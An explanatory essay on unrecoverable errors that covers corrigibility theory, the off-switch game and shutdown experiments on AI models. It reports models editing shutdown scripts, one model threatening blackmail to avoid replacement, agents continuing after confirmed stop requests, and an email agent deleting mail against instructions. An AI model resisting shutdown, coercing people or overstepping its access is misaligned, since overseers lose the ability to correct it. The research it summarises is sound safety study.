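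These points lower the estimate of the risk by an unknown amount, but they do little to change the decision because the benefit of making mirror cells is small. Chemists can make mirror proteins without them, so restraint would mainly make production slower and more expensive. With malaria, by contrast, waiting may lead to tens of thousands of deaths a year. Imperiale and Casadevall, despite their reservations, also conclude that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

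It is harder to see how anyone could show that mirror life was safe. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* quotes the record of a British government meeting in January 2025, according to which many of the risks will remain unclear unless somebody creates mirror life. This resembles the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which the only complete test is the irreversible act. Researchers can still learn something by exposing immune cells to isolated mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, and Adamala and colleagues recommend such work.

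Governments have begun to respond. Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the scientists' recommendations in September 2025. In July 2026, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, and a footnote puts the creation of mirror organisms in that category. Eleven days later, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, wrote that governments had not yet set out policy responses. That overlooks the footnote, although a ban on federal funding falls far short of a plan.

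RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) argues for such a plan and rejects the usual approach of watching a technology and managing its harms as they appear. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises the reasoning that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Safeguards would therefore have to be in place before then and cover everyone able to do the work. The American ban covers only federally funded work, and the policy says that stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimate of ten to 30 years and about half a billion dollars to create a mirror microbe, so legislators probably still have time, but a rich private backer could afford the attempt.

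## Interference with the means of correction

Most engineered systems have some kind of switch, but it can fail just when people need it. Sometimes the fault disables the means of correction, as when a burst pipe floods the cellar that contains its shut-off valve. In other cases the means of correction still works, but using it makes the problem worse. If the bedrooms are too hot and someone opens the hall window to let out some heat, cold air reaches the thermostat, the boiler runs harder and the bedrooms get hotter still.

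Suppose a landlord pays the caretaker of a block of flats a bonus for every day the hall stays at 20 °C. The tenants keep turning the dial down, so the caretaker puts a locked cover over it. If the heating valve is in the cellar, a plumber can solve that problem for good by moving it upstairs, and anyone who understands the thermostat will leave the window shut. But if the tenants break the lock, the caretaker may buy a stronger one, because the bonus still gives him a reason to.

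### CrowdStrike's update

CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent its customers' Windows machines a faulty file that made Windows crash. The cause was a software fault rather than a wrong goal. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a bug in the program that checks such files had let this one through.

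CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it, and machines that connected later were not affected. By then the file had affected about 8.5 million machines, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*.

The company noticed the problem, found the cause and decided what to do within those 78 minutes, but repairing the crashed machines took much longer. CrowdStrike replaces a bad file by sending a good one over the internet, and a machine that crashes as it starts up may never connect. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft releases CrowdStrike Recovery Tool* notes that restarting the machine led to the same crash. Some machines stayed online long enough to fetch the new file, though Stanford University IT's *CrowdStrike Outage Affecting Windows Computers Worldwide* warned that this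 might take 15 to 20 restarts.

People had to repair the other machines by hand. Microsoft's *CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows endpoints causing an 0x50 or 0x7E error message* gives the steps: start the machine in a restricted mode, find the file and delete it. If the disk was encrypted, the technician might also need a recovery key, so encryption meant to keep thieves out could also block the repair. If each repair took 15 minutes, a firm with 10,000 crashed machines and 50 technicians would need 50 hours from each technician.

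CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by 29 July the number of machines online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete, but it had taken ten days.

CrowdStrike promised to send future updates to a small group of machines first. If it had sent this update to 1% of the 8.5 million and then stopped, 85,000 machines would have needed repair. These files let the software recognise new kinds of attack, so a slower release leaves the machines updated last without that protection for longer.

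### Chernobyl's shutdown button

At 01:23:40 on 26 April 1986, an operator at the Chernobyl nuclear power station pressed the emergency shutdown button. The button was supposed to drive neutron-absorbing rods into the reactor core and stop the chain reaction. Three seconds later, alarms signalled that power was rising too fast. The operating log, which Nuclear Engineering International quotes in its timeline, records severe shocks and rods that stopped before they were fully inserted.

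IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) describes how lowering the control rods could speed up the reaction. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water below it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel, so the reaction there sped up before the absorber arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in, whereas a reactor close to prompt critical can multiply its power in well under a second.

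The design also made any surge more dangerous, because the reaction could grow stronger as the cooling water boiled away. Losing all the water could add four to five times the reactivity that makes a reactor prompt critical. That night, a rise in power tended to cause a further rise. The operators also had little warning of how few absorbers remained in the core, because the computer that calculated this was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes each time.

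Nuclear Engineering International says that specialists still disagree about whether the runaway started with the graphite or with water boiling as the pumps slowed down. The design therefore shows that a shutdown system can add to the danger, but not that pressing the button caused the explosion.

Soviet experts told the IAEA in 1986 that Chernobyl's operators had broken rules. The 1992 report gave much more weight to the reactor's design, and the graphite was a design fault. Knight Capital's staff also made their problem worse by trying to fix it, but they had misjudged the cause, whereas Chernobyl's operators used the shutdown button for its intended purpose. Testing the rods during normal operation might not have revealed the problem, because the effect depended on how power was distributed in the core and how the operators were running the reactor.

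### The Boeing 737 MAX

A correction can also work for a few seconds before the system reverses it. A program called MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aim was sensible, since flying too nose-high can cause a stall. But on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down again after the pilots raised it. Both aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

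The pilots could raise the nose again with a switch on the control column, which also interrupted MCAS. But about five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again, because the sensor reading was still wrong. If each push moves the tail surface by 2 degrees and the pilot restores only 1.5, the surface will be 5 degrees out of position after ten rounds. Because each correction raises the nose, the pilot may not realise that the tail surface is moving further out of position.

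To stop this for good, the pilots had to cut power to the motor that moved the tail surface. They then had to turn a wheel by hand, which can be extremely hard at high speed. The Ethiopian crew cut the power but couldn't move the wheel enough, and later turned the power back on.

The false reading was a malfunction, but MCAS also had a design fault in that it relied on one sensor and could repeat its command without limit. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time they showed the nose too high. These changes were enough because MCAS had no goal that the pilots' corrections threatened, and it could not look for another way to push the nose down.

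### The off-switch game

A robot told to fetch coffee can't fetch it after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to keep running even if it has no fear of death. The same is true of almost any task. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumed that the robot would never hinder the human. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot has a reason not to hinder the human.

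In their game, the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or press the off switch.

Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot does best by leaving the switch alone.

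Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad and the human always judges correctly. The expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 10 = 6 higher than that of switching itself off, because the robot gains the good outcome, and 0.4 × 20 = 8 higher than that of acting immediately, because it avoids the bad one. The advantage of waiting is the smaller of these differences, 6.

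The result changes if the human makes mistakes. The last column assumes that she makes the wrong choice one time in ten.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act immediately | Wait for a human who is always right | Wait for a human who is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

When the robot is certain, even a perfect human cannot improve the outcome, and a fallible one can only make it worse. With these numbers, the robot does better by disabling the switch once it is more than about 95% confident.

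Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is good, but the action's value to the human is actually −20. When she reaches for the switch, the robot treats her attempt as one of her mistakes and stops her. Certainty about a wrong goal therefore removes the robot's reason to defer when the human most needs the switch.

A machine should sometimes overrule a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. They also warn that designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no basis for choosing which actions to propose. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty accurately reflects the information it has.

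### Uncertainty about the wrong things

The game assumes that the true goal is among the possibilities the robot considers. Before the game appeared, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had argued in *Corrigibility* that it might not be. Their example is a system whose goal is to give people as much internal satisfaction as possible. The programmers expect that if it does something alarming, they can just tell it they are dissatisfied. But the system is uncertain only about what satisfies people. It may try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop the drugging.

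In the game, the robot might assign drugging people a value of either +10 or +8. Whatever it learns, it gives no weight to a value of −20, because its designers left that possibility out. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found that a robot with a faulty model of what people value may ignore a shutdown command. The paper argues that people need a shutdown button mainly when every other safeguard has failed, so a button that works only if the robot's model is right isn't much use.

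*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the weaker conclusion that, when the human reasons imperfectly, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. Uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference in that model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limitation, that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn from other sources, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

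### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues wanted a system that would accept correction even if its makers had got its goal wrong, and called such a system *corrigible*. It lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, preferably helps them do so, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure breaks, the system repairs it or at least tells the programmers. It also stays correctable as it changes, and makes sure any new systems it builds are correctable too.

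"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies a small part of the problem of agents interfering with their own correction, using an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and should have no reason either to prevent a press or to cause one. Any agents it builds should obey shutdown commands too. Otherwise, the original agent should pursue its normal goal.

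An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when told to, but the size of the reward matters. Suppose running normally is worth 10 to the agent and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90% by deceiving its programmers. Either deception takes effort, which reduces the value of running normally to 9.

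| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the agent receives a reward of 0 for being shut down, it does best by preventing anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If the reward is 20, it does best by getting itself shut down, and it might behave dangerously to frighten its programmers into pressing the button. It leaves the button alone only when being shut down and continuing to run are worth about the same to it.

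The value of running normally keeps changing, so a fixed reward for shutdown won't keep matching it. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the paper, had proposed a solution called *utility indifference*. It keeps adjusting the reward so that the agent always expects the same value whether or not someone presses the button. The agent then has no reason to try to change the chance of a press.

However, Soares and colleagues found two problems with the version they studied. Suppose the agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could spend an hour adding a feature that stops the machines when someone presses the shutdown button. It won't, because its compensation makes shutdown worth the same to it whether or not the machines stop.

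The other problem is that an agent designed to be indifferent to the button can still have a reason to get itself shut down whenever a chance event goes badly. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5. It can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The agent receives that same value as compensation when the arm presses the button, so building the arm raises its expected score from 5 to 10.

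Designers could add penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button, but Soares and colleagues thought this was the wrong approach, like adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. The agent would still have a reason to resist shutdown, and would look for ways to resist that the penalties didn't cover. They concluded that no proposal met all their requirements. They also noted that "shut down" is hard to define. If the agent controls a crane with a load in the air, cutting the power could be the most dangerous choice.

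### Later proposals

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed changing how an agent compares outcomes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes his agent as neutral about how long it runs. The agent prefers one outcome to another only if both last the same length of time.

Suppose an agent makes 3 cups of coffee if someone presses its shutdown button after an hour and 30 if it runs all day, and each is equally likely. If it blocked the button, it would make one cup fewer in either case, but its chance of running all day would rise to 90%. An ordinary agent would block the button, because that raises its average from 16.5 cups to 26.3. Thornley's agent compares only days of the same length. Blocking would leave it with 2 cups instead of 3 on a short day and 29 instead of 30 on a full day, so it leaves the button alone. For the same reason, it wouldn't give up any coffee to have the button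 pressed.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Even if the command fails only once in a million times, the agent may give full weight to what it would do in that case. The paper argues that this can make the agent perform worse and does not guarantee corrigibility. It proposes a method that it says can convert any goal into one that accepts updates, with an extension to cover agents that the system creates.

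*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. Such an AI would shut itself down if it gained control of its off switch. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent like this could threaten people to make them shut it down, but Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious than it seems.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires only that an agent comply with shutdown requests in specified circumstances, and drops the rule that it must never cause one. An agent that foresees it is about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should ask someone to stop it. This is reasonable, but the designer then has to specify the circumstances, and may get those wrong as well as the goal.

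The formal results are mixed. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that its agent meets six requirements, including versions of the five set by Soares and colleagues, if three conditions hold and the builders take certain physical precautions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the original requirements across a broad class of problems in which the agent can tamper with its own reward. Both results can be true because a design that works under favourable conditions can still fail in the general case.

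It is also unclear how well these models describe current AI. Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, and training shapes its behaviour in ways nobody fully understands. *The Veto Variable* discusses a suggestion by the researcher Paul Christiano that training could reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, until accepting correction becomes a stable habit. Experiments are needed to find out whether training has done this.

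### Shutdown experiments

In 2025, Palisade Research, which later ran the replication tests, gave AI models simple maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that its computer was about to shut down. The model could edit the shutdown script. News Ghana reports that OpenAI's o3 disabled or changed the script in 79 of 100 runs.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied that unclear instructions could explain much of the effect. The models were supposed both to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down, and a model might have guessed wrongly which instruction mattered more.

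Palisade also told the models to allow shutdown even if they hadn't finished, and to put this above every other instruction. The rate of resistance for xAI's Grok 4 fell from 92.6% to 72%, but it rose to 97% when the researchers moved the instruction to the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that rank above a user's messages. If unclear priorities were the whole explanation, the instruction should have stopped the resistance, so they probably explain some of it but not all, at least for this model.

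These results don't show that the models wanted to survive. News Ghana reports that many researchers favour a simpler explanation, that training rewarded models more for finishing tasks than for following instructions. Whatever the cause, a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths is interfering with correction.

In another 2025 test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had a chance to influence the people who would decide whether to replace it. It read fictional emails suggesting that an engineer planned the replacement and was having an affair. According to News Ghana, it threatened to reveal the affair in about 84% of runs. The threats appeared when it had no ordinary way to avoid replacement, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in normal use.

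### Who is asking?

A model may also treat a shutdown request as possibly fake. AI agents read web pages and files written by strangers, and developers train them to ignore instructions hidden there. An agent that obeyed every shutdown instruction it read would be easy to sabotage.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven recent models would stop when asked. They took records of agents working on software tasks, inserted a request to stop and had the model continue from there. The model could use a tool to check whether the request came from its operator. They ran 63,000 tests and counted a model as non-compliant if it refused, postponed stopping or carried on working. The overall non-compliance rate was between 0.8% and 3.6%, depending on the set of tasks.

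They also ran a smaller version without the checking tool, and another in which they hid a false request in data the model was reading. The table gives the results for one set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Did not comply, with a way to check | Did not comply, with no way to check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
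| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the requests it couldn't check, but none of those it could. This supports a version of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's argument, since much of what looks like resistance disappears when the model can check who is asking. Gemini usually complied, but it also stopped for most of the false requests.

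Some models carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine. In the tests based on real developers' conversations, this accounted for 61% of the non-compliant responses. A few models had misread the request. Kimi, told that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Others evidently agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. These cases made up 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in that set, so the true rate of resistance there is probably lower than reported.

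The low rates are encouraging, but the test covers only one kind of interference. Unlike the models in Palisade's experiment, these had no shutdown script to edit, and Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that persuaded its operator never to ask would score as fully compliant. The agents were also pursuing assigned tasks, so the results may not apply to a model that had acquired a harmful goal in training.

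### The agent that kept deleting email

Entrepreneur's *Why Executives Are Suddenly Very Nervous About Autonomous AI*, an opinion piece that draws on reporting by Business Insider, describes a 2026 case in which Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it not to act without her approval. The inbox seems to have been too large for the agent's working memory. Agents often handle this by condensing the earlier conversation, and Yue's instruction to wait was apparently lost.

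The agent began deleting Yue's email. She messaged it to stop, but it carried on. By the time she ran to the computer and ended the program, she had lost data. The agent had lost an instruction that Yue relied on as a safeguard, and nothing suggests that it was trying to protect itself. It is unclear why it also ignored her new messages.

Of her two ways of stopping it, sending a message could work only if the model read it and acted on it, while ending the program didn't depend on the model. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an instruction as "only another consideration the model weighs". The model can't delete an email by itself. It produces a request to delete, and a separate program with access to the account carries it out. Anyone who can take away that program's access can stop the deletions, whatever the model produces.

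Yue's second method worked because the agent was running on a machine she could reach. If it had been on a rented server, she would have had to set up in advance some other way to end the program or revoke its access.

### Testing the stop

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends that organisations hold "stand-down drills" before they give agents access to important systems. In a drill, an organisation would tell an agent to stop and then, without relying on the agent's reply that it has stopped, check that it is no longer doing anything and can no longer reach those systems.

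The article also recommends drills with whole teams of agents, because about 1,200 of them communicated in the Hugging Face incident. Even if the agents don't cooperate, it is harder to stop all of them when there are more. If each of 1,200 agents obeys a stop request 99% of the time, about 12 will still be running. For the average to be below one, each would have to obey more than 99.9% of the time.

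Revoking the agents' shared access could stop them all at once, regardless of how many would have obeyed an order to stop. But this works only if the organisation controls every route the agents are using. OpenAI's agents had found routes of their own, so revoking only the access OpenAI had given them might have left some running. A drill with well-behaved agents could miss this problem, so testers should also deliberately leave one agent running with a spare password and see whether the staff find it.

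## Which combinations of conditions make an error unrecoverable

Any one of the five conditions, on its own, is a poor guide to how an error will end. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed machines and cut them off from the usual means of repair, yet nearly all of them were working again within ten days. Australia still has cane toads, although they have never interfered with attempts to stop them. Comparing cases on all five conditions may be more informative.

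### Ten cases

The ratings below follow rough rules. An error is *fast* if most of the harm was under way within two hours. It is *opaque* if, for most of the time it lasted, people either didn't notice or couldn't explain the trouble. It is *irreversible* if some serious effects last a lifetime no matter how much anyone spends on them. It *replicates* if it copies itself without help, and it *blocks correction* if it disables or undoes people's attempts to stop it. A question mark means the rating is doubtful.

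| Case | Type of error | Fast | Opaque | Irreversible | Replicates | Blocks correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Software fault | Yes | Yes | No | No | No? | Unrecoverable for the firm; the market carried on |
| Flash crash | Wrong goal, in a market short of buyers | Yes | Yes | No | No | No? | Correctable for the market; containable at best for some investors |
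| Slammer | Misuse | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Correctable for most victims |
| CrowdStrike | Software fault | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Correctable |
| Therac-25 | Software fault | Yes? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unrecoverable for patients who died; containable for the hospitals |
| Patient-selection program | Wrong goal | No | Yes | Yes? | No | No | Containable; effect on health unknown |
| CFCs | Wrong goal, loosely | No | Yes | Yes? | No | No | Unrecoverable for people with fatal skin cancer; containable for humanity |
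| Cane toads | Design fault | No | No | Yes | Yes | No? | Close to unrecoverable for one large lizard; bearable for Australia |
| Type 2 polio vaccine | Design fault | No | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Unrecoverable for children paralysed for life; bearable for their countries |
| Chernobyl | Design fault | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes? | Unrecoverable for those it killed; containable for the country |

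The doubtful ratings have these reasons:

- Knight's technicians spread the fault while trying to fix it, but the fault itself didn't stop them from disconnecting the system.
- In the flash crash, the trading firms' own pauses made matters worse, but the exchange's pause still worked.
- Each Therac-25 overdose took moments, but the series of six lasted 19 months.
- A patient who missed extra help last year can't have last year's help now, but nobody measured how many became sicker as a result.
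- The ozone layer is recovering, though too slowly for many of the people alive when it thinned.
- Nothing about the toads blocks correction, but nobody ever had a way to recall them.
- The type 2 virus can spread for months before it officially counts as vaccine-derived, though health workers do look for it. The vaccine they use against an outbreak can also start another.
- Specialists still disagree about whether Chernobyl's shutdown button started the runaway.

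### Testing the conditions one at a time

None of the five conditions is necessary for an unrecoverable error. CFCs did their damage slowly, Knight's servers and the Therac-25 didn't replicate, and the hospitals could have switched off the Therac-25 on any day.

Irreversibility is nearly necessary, because Knight is the only clearly unrecoverable case without it. Knight's loss was reversible in principle, since lost money can be replaced, but it was too large for Knight to survive as an independent company. Opacity is nearly necessary too. The toads are the only counterexample in the table, and only if the lizard's decline counts as unrecoverable. This is partly because people usually stop a harm that they can see and explain, though they can't always do so, as when a driver skids on ice towards a wall.

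No single condition is sufficient either. Slammer was fast and replicated, and the flash crash was fast and opaque, but most of the harm in both cases was correctable. CrowdStrike's file blocked the normal repair, so technicians did it by hand. In most cases with irreversible effects, somebody did suffer an unrecoverable loss, but that is almost true by definition. A permanent loss can still be bearable, as it was for the couple who lost their oak.

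Knight and the flash crash have the same ratings on all five conditions, but the market recovered from a violent half-hour of trading, while Knight could not withstand 45 minutes of unwanted trades. Something outside the five conditions must explain the difference.

Every error in the table was recoverable for the largest party it affected, so the table gives no direct evidence about which combination of conditions could ruin a whole society.

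### What each condition might contribute

Speed and opacity may affect how much harm occurs before a correction, and replication may determine whether that harm stays bounded. Whether correction is possible at all may depend on irreversibility and the loss of a correction channel.

The first part is easy to see when harm builds up at a steady rate:

harm before correction = harm per minute × response time

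Speed increases the loss per minute, and opacity increases the time it takes to find and stop the error. Knight lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes, or roughly $450 million in total. If staff had found and stopped the fault in five minutes, the firm would have lost about $50 million. If the servers had traded at a tenth of the speed, it would have lost about $45 million over the full 45 minutes.

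Harm from something that replicates can keep growing after people stop releasing it. Once factories stopped making CFCs, the amount in the air could only fall, but cane toads kept spreading long after people had stopped releasing them. Replicating harm still has a limit, which depends on how much the copies can reach rather than how much people release. The Slammer worm, for example, ran short of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

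Slammer and the toads both replicated, but only the toads are permanent, because owners could clear the worm with a restart and a patch, and nobody has an equivalent for toads. CrowdStrike's customers had lost one correction channel, but technicians could still fix the machines in person. Losing a channel therefore makes an error permanent only if no other channel works, and an error can be just as permanent if there was never a channel at all.

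Knight doesn't fit this division. Its loss was reversible in principle, nothing replicated, and staff could have disconnected the system, so correction remained possible throughout. Speed and opacity were still enough to ruin the firm because the loss exceeded what it could bear.

The conditions also produce one another. Anyone can remove a single toad, and the toads are permanent only because they breed. Chernobyl's control rods moved too slowly to stop a sudden surge, so speed alone could leave the operators without a working shutdown system. The hypothesis is a good guide to what to look for in a system, but its three parts are not separate.

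### How much one error can reach

The missing condition may be exposure, which is how much a single error can reach of what a party depends on. Knight's servers could trade with far more money than the firm could afford to lose. The flash crash affected a whole market, but the market recovered most of its lost value within the hour.

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a similar idea central to his later work on disasters. A review of his book *The Next Catastrophe* in American Scientist lists "concentrations of energy", such as dams and stores of explosive or toxic substances, and concentrations of people living near them among his causes of vulnerability. Perrow (2011) compares leaks at two Union Carbide plants. In December 1984 the company's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas and killed thousands of people. A very similar accident the following year at its plant in Institute,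 West Virginia, sent about 135 people to hospital; the gas was less toxic and the wind was blowing the right way. The company promised to store only as much of the most toxic gas as it needed, which would have reduced exposure without making a leak any less likely, but it soon went back to storing large amounts.

Dividing a system into separate parts can also reduce the chance that all of it fails at once. Suppose a town gets its water from one reservoir, which has a 1% chance of contamination each year. About once a century, the whole town has to drink bottled water. If the town uses ten separate wells instead, each with the same 1% chance, the average share of people affected is still 1% a year. At least a tenth of the town needs bottled water about one year in ten, but the chance that all ten wells fail in the same year is negligible, and neighbours can share water while a well is contaminated.

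This works only if the wells fail independently. If all ten pumps use the same faulty software, the town is exposed in the same way it was with the reservoir. The machines that CrowdStrike's file crashed belonged to thousands of separate organisations, but they all accepted the same update.

Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, recommends this kind of division, which he calls modularity. In the nineteenth century, he writes, New England's textile mills were huge, efficient and vulnerable to downturns, fires and floods. Philadelphia's industry was just as large but consisted of many small firms. If one ran out of orders, its workers moved to another nearby.

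High exposure doesn't by itself make an error unrecoverable. CFCs reached the whole atmosphere, and humanity could still contain the damage. Exposure does seem to be necessary, since an error can't ruin a person or group without reaching most of what they rely on. This is nearly true by definition, but exposure is still useful because people can often measure it in advance. An inspector can count the tonnes of gas in a tank and the houses downwind before anything leaks.

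### Normal accidents

Perrow's best-known theory came earlier, from his study of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he blamed two features together. *Interactive complexity* means parts of a system can affect each other in ways its designers didn't plan and its operators can't understand at the time. *Tight coupling* means a change in one part quickly changes others. When a system has both, small failures will sometimes combine and spread before anyone can step in, however careful everyone is. Perrow called the result a normal accident because he thought it was inevitable in such a system. He thought that a system should perhaps not exist if such an accident could be catastrophic.

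His two features correspond roughly to opacity and speed. They fit the flash crash well, since each firm's pause was sensible by itself but nobody had foreseen their combined effect. They fit toads and CFCs less well, because those did their harm slowly and outside any control room.

The theory covers fewer disasters than people often assume. Perrow says that neither Chernobyl nor the 2011 Fukushima reactor accident was a normal accident, because the people in charge did not try hard to be safe. Fukushima's power company admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. In his view, complexity and coupling made such disasters worse but didn't cause them. By that standard, Knight's failure wouldn't be a normal accident either, because the company had no procedure for disconnecting its servers.

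Other researchers looked for dangerous systems that rarely fail. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. They found that the crews were remarkably reliable, even though aircraft take off and land on a short, crowded, moving deck and almost the entire crew changes about every 40 months.

Part of their explanation concerns the correction loop. Events on deck can move too fast for a sailor to ask permission up the chain of command, so even the lowest-ranking person there may stop flight operations at once, and must do so if something looks wrong. The Navy doesn't punish a sailor who stops them unnecessarily, and often publicly congratulates one who was right. This almost removes the delay between noticing a problem and acting on it. Knight's staff also noticed the trouble quickly, but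 they kept the system connected while they looked for the cause.

Constant training matters too. Rochlin and colleagues followed one ship whose preparation the Navy had shortened by two weeks to save money. The crew finished training in the middle of a demanding exercise, with visibly higher risks to people and equipment.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that aircraft carriers aren't a counterexample to Perrow because they aren't tightly coupled in his sense. Rochlin's team watched them in peacetime, when officers could delay a flight or send it elsewhere. Air traffic control, another supposedly reliable system, is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Two airliners flying towards each other,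 each at 900 km/h, close 30 kilometres a minute, so another 15 kilometres between them gives the controller 30 more seconds. Dulac and colleagues conclude that these cases support Perrow more than they refute him. They also point out that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities.

They object that Perrow gave up too easily. He considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and rightly noted that extra safety devices add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke loose, blocked the coolant and led to a partial meltdown. But designers can also use less dangerous materials, simplify the system or loosen its coupling. They can also limit the harm from failures without predicting every cause. Ships carry lifeboats for this reason, and the hardware circuits on the Therac-20 worked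 on the same principle.

Fast, complex systems can avoid disaster, but the best evidence for this comes from systems whose designers left time to correct errors. We can't infer from this evidence how well a skilled organisation would manage without that time.

### The dilemma of control

Perrow was mostly concerned with accidents that unfold in minutes or hours. David Collingridge, in *The social control of technology* (1980), applied a similar argument to technologies that develop over decades. When a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries, jobs and habits depend on it, and "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and describe it as the most cited part of a larger body of work that people tend to overlook.

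People discover the error after it has become hard to correct. By then, companies that profit from the technology lobby against change, and customers who rely on it don't want to give it up. This can happen even if the technology itself does nothing to stop people from correcting it.

Collingridge recommended decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. He called these decisions, rather than machines, *corrigible*. Mistakes take longer to discover and correct, and are more expensive to fix, in projects that take a long time to build, come in large units, need a lot of capital or depend on special infrastructure. A country that builds 100 small power stations over 20 years can change the design after the tenth, but if it builds one enormous station, it discovers the mistake after it has spent the money.

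Experience since then has been better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that people can often foresee a new technology's harm because it occurs in a familiar way. A new engine, for example, still emits known gases that regulators know how to limit. The paper finds that the hardest environmental problems came from newly discovered ways of causing harm, even when the product was old, as with CFCs.

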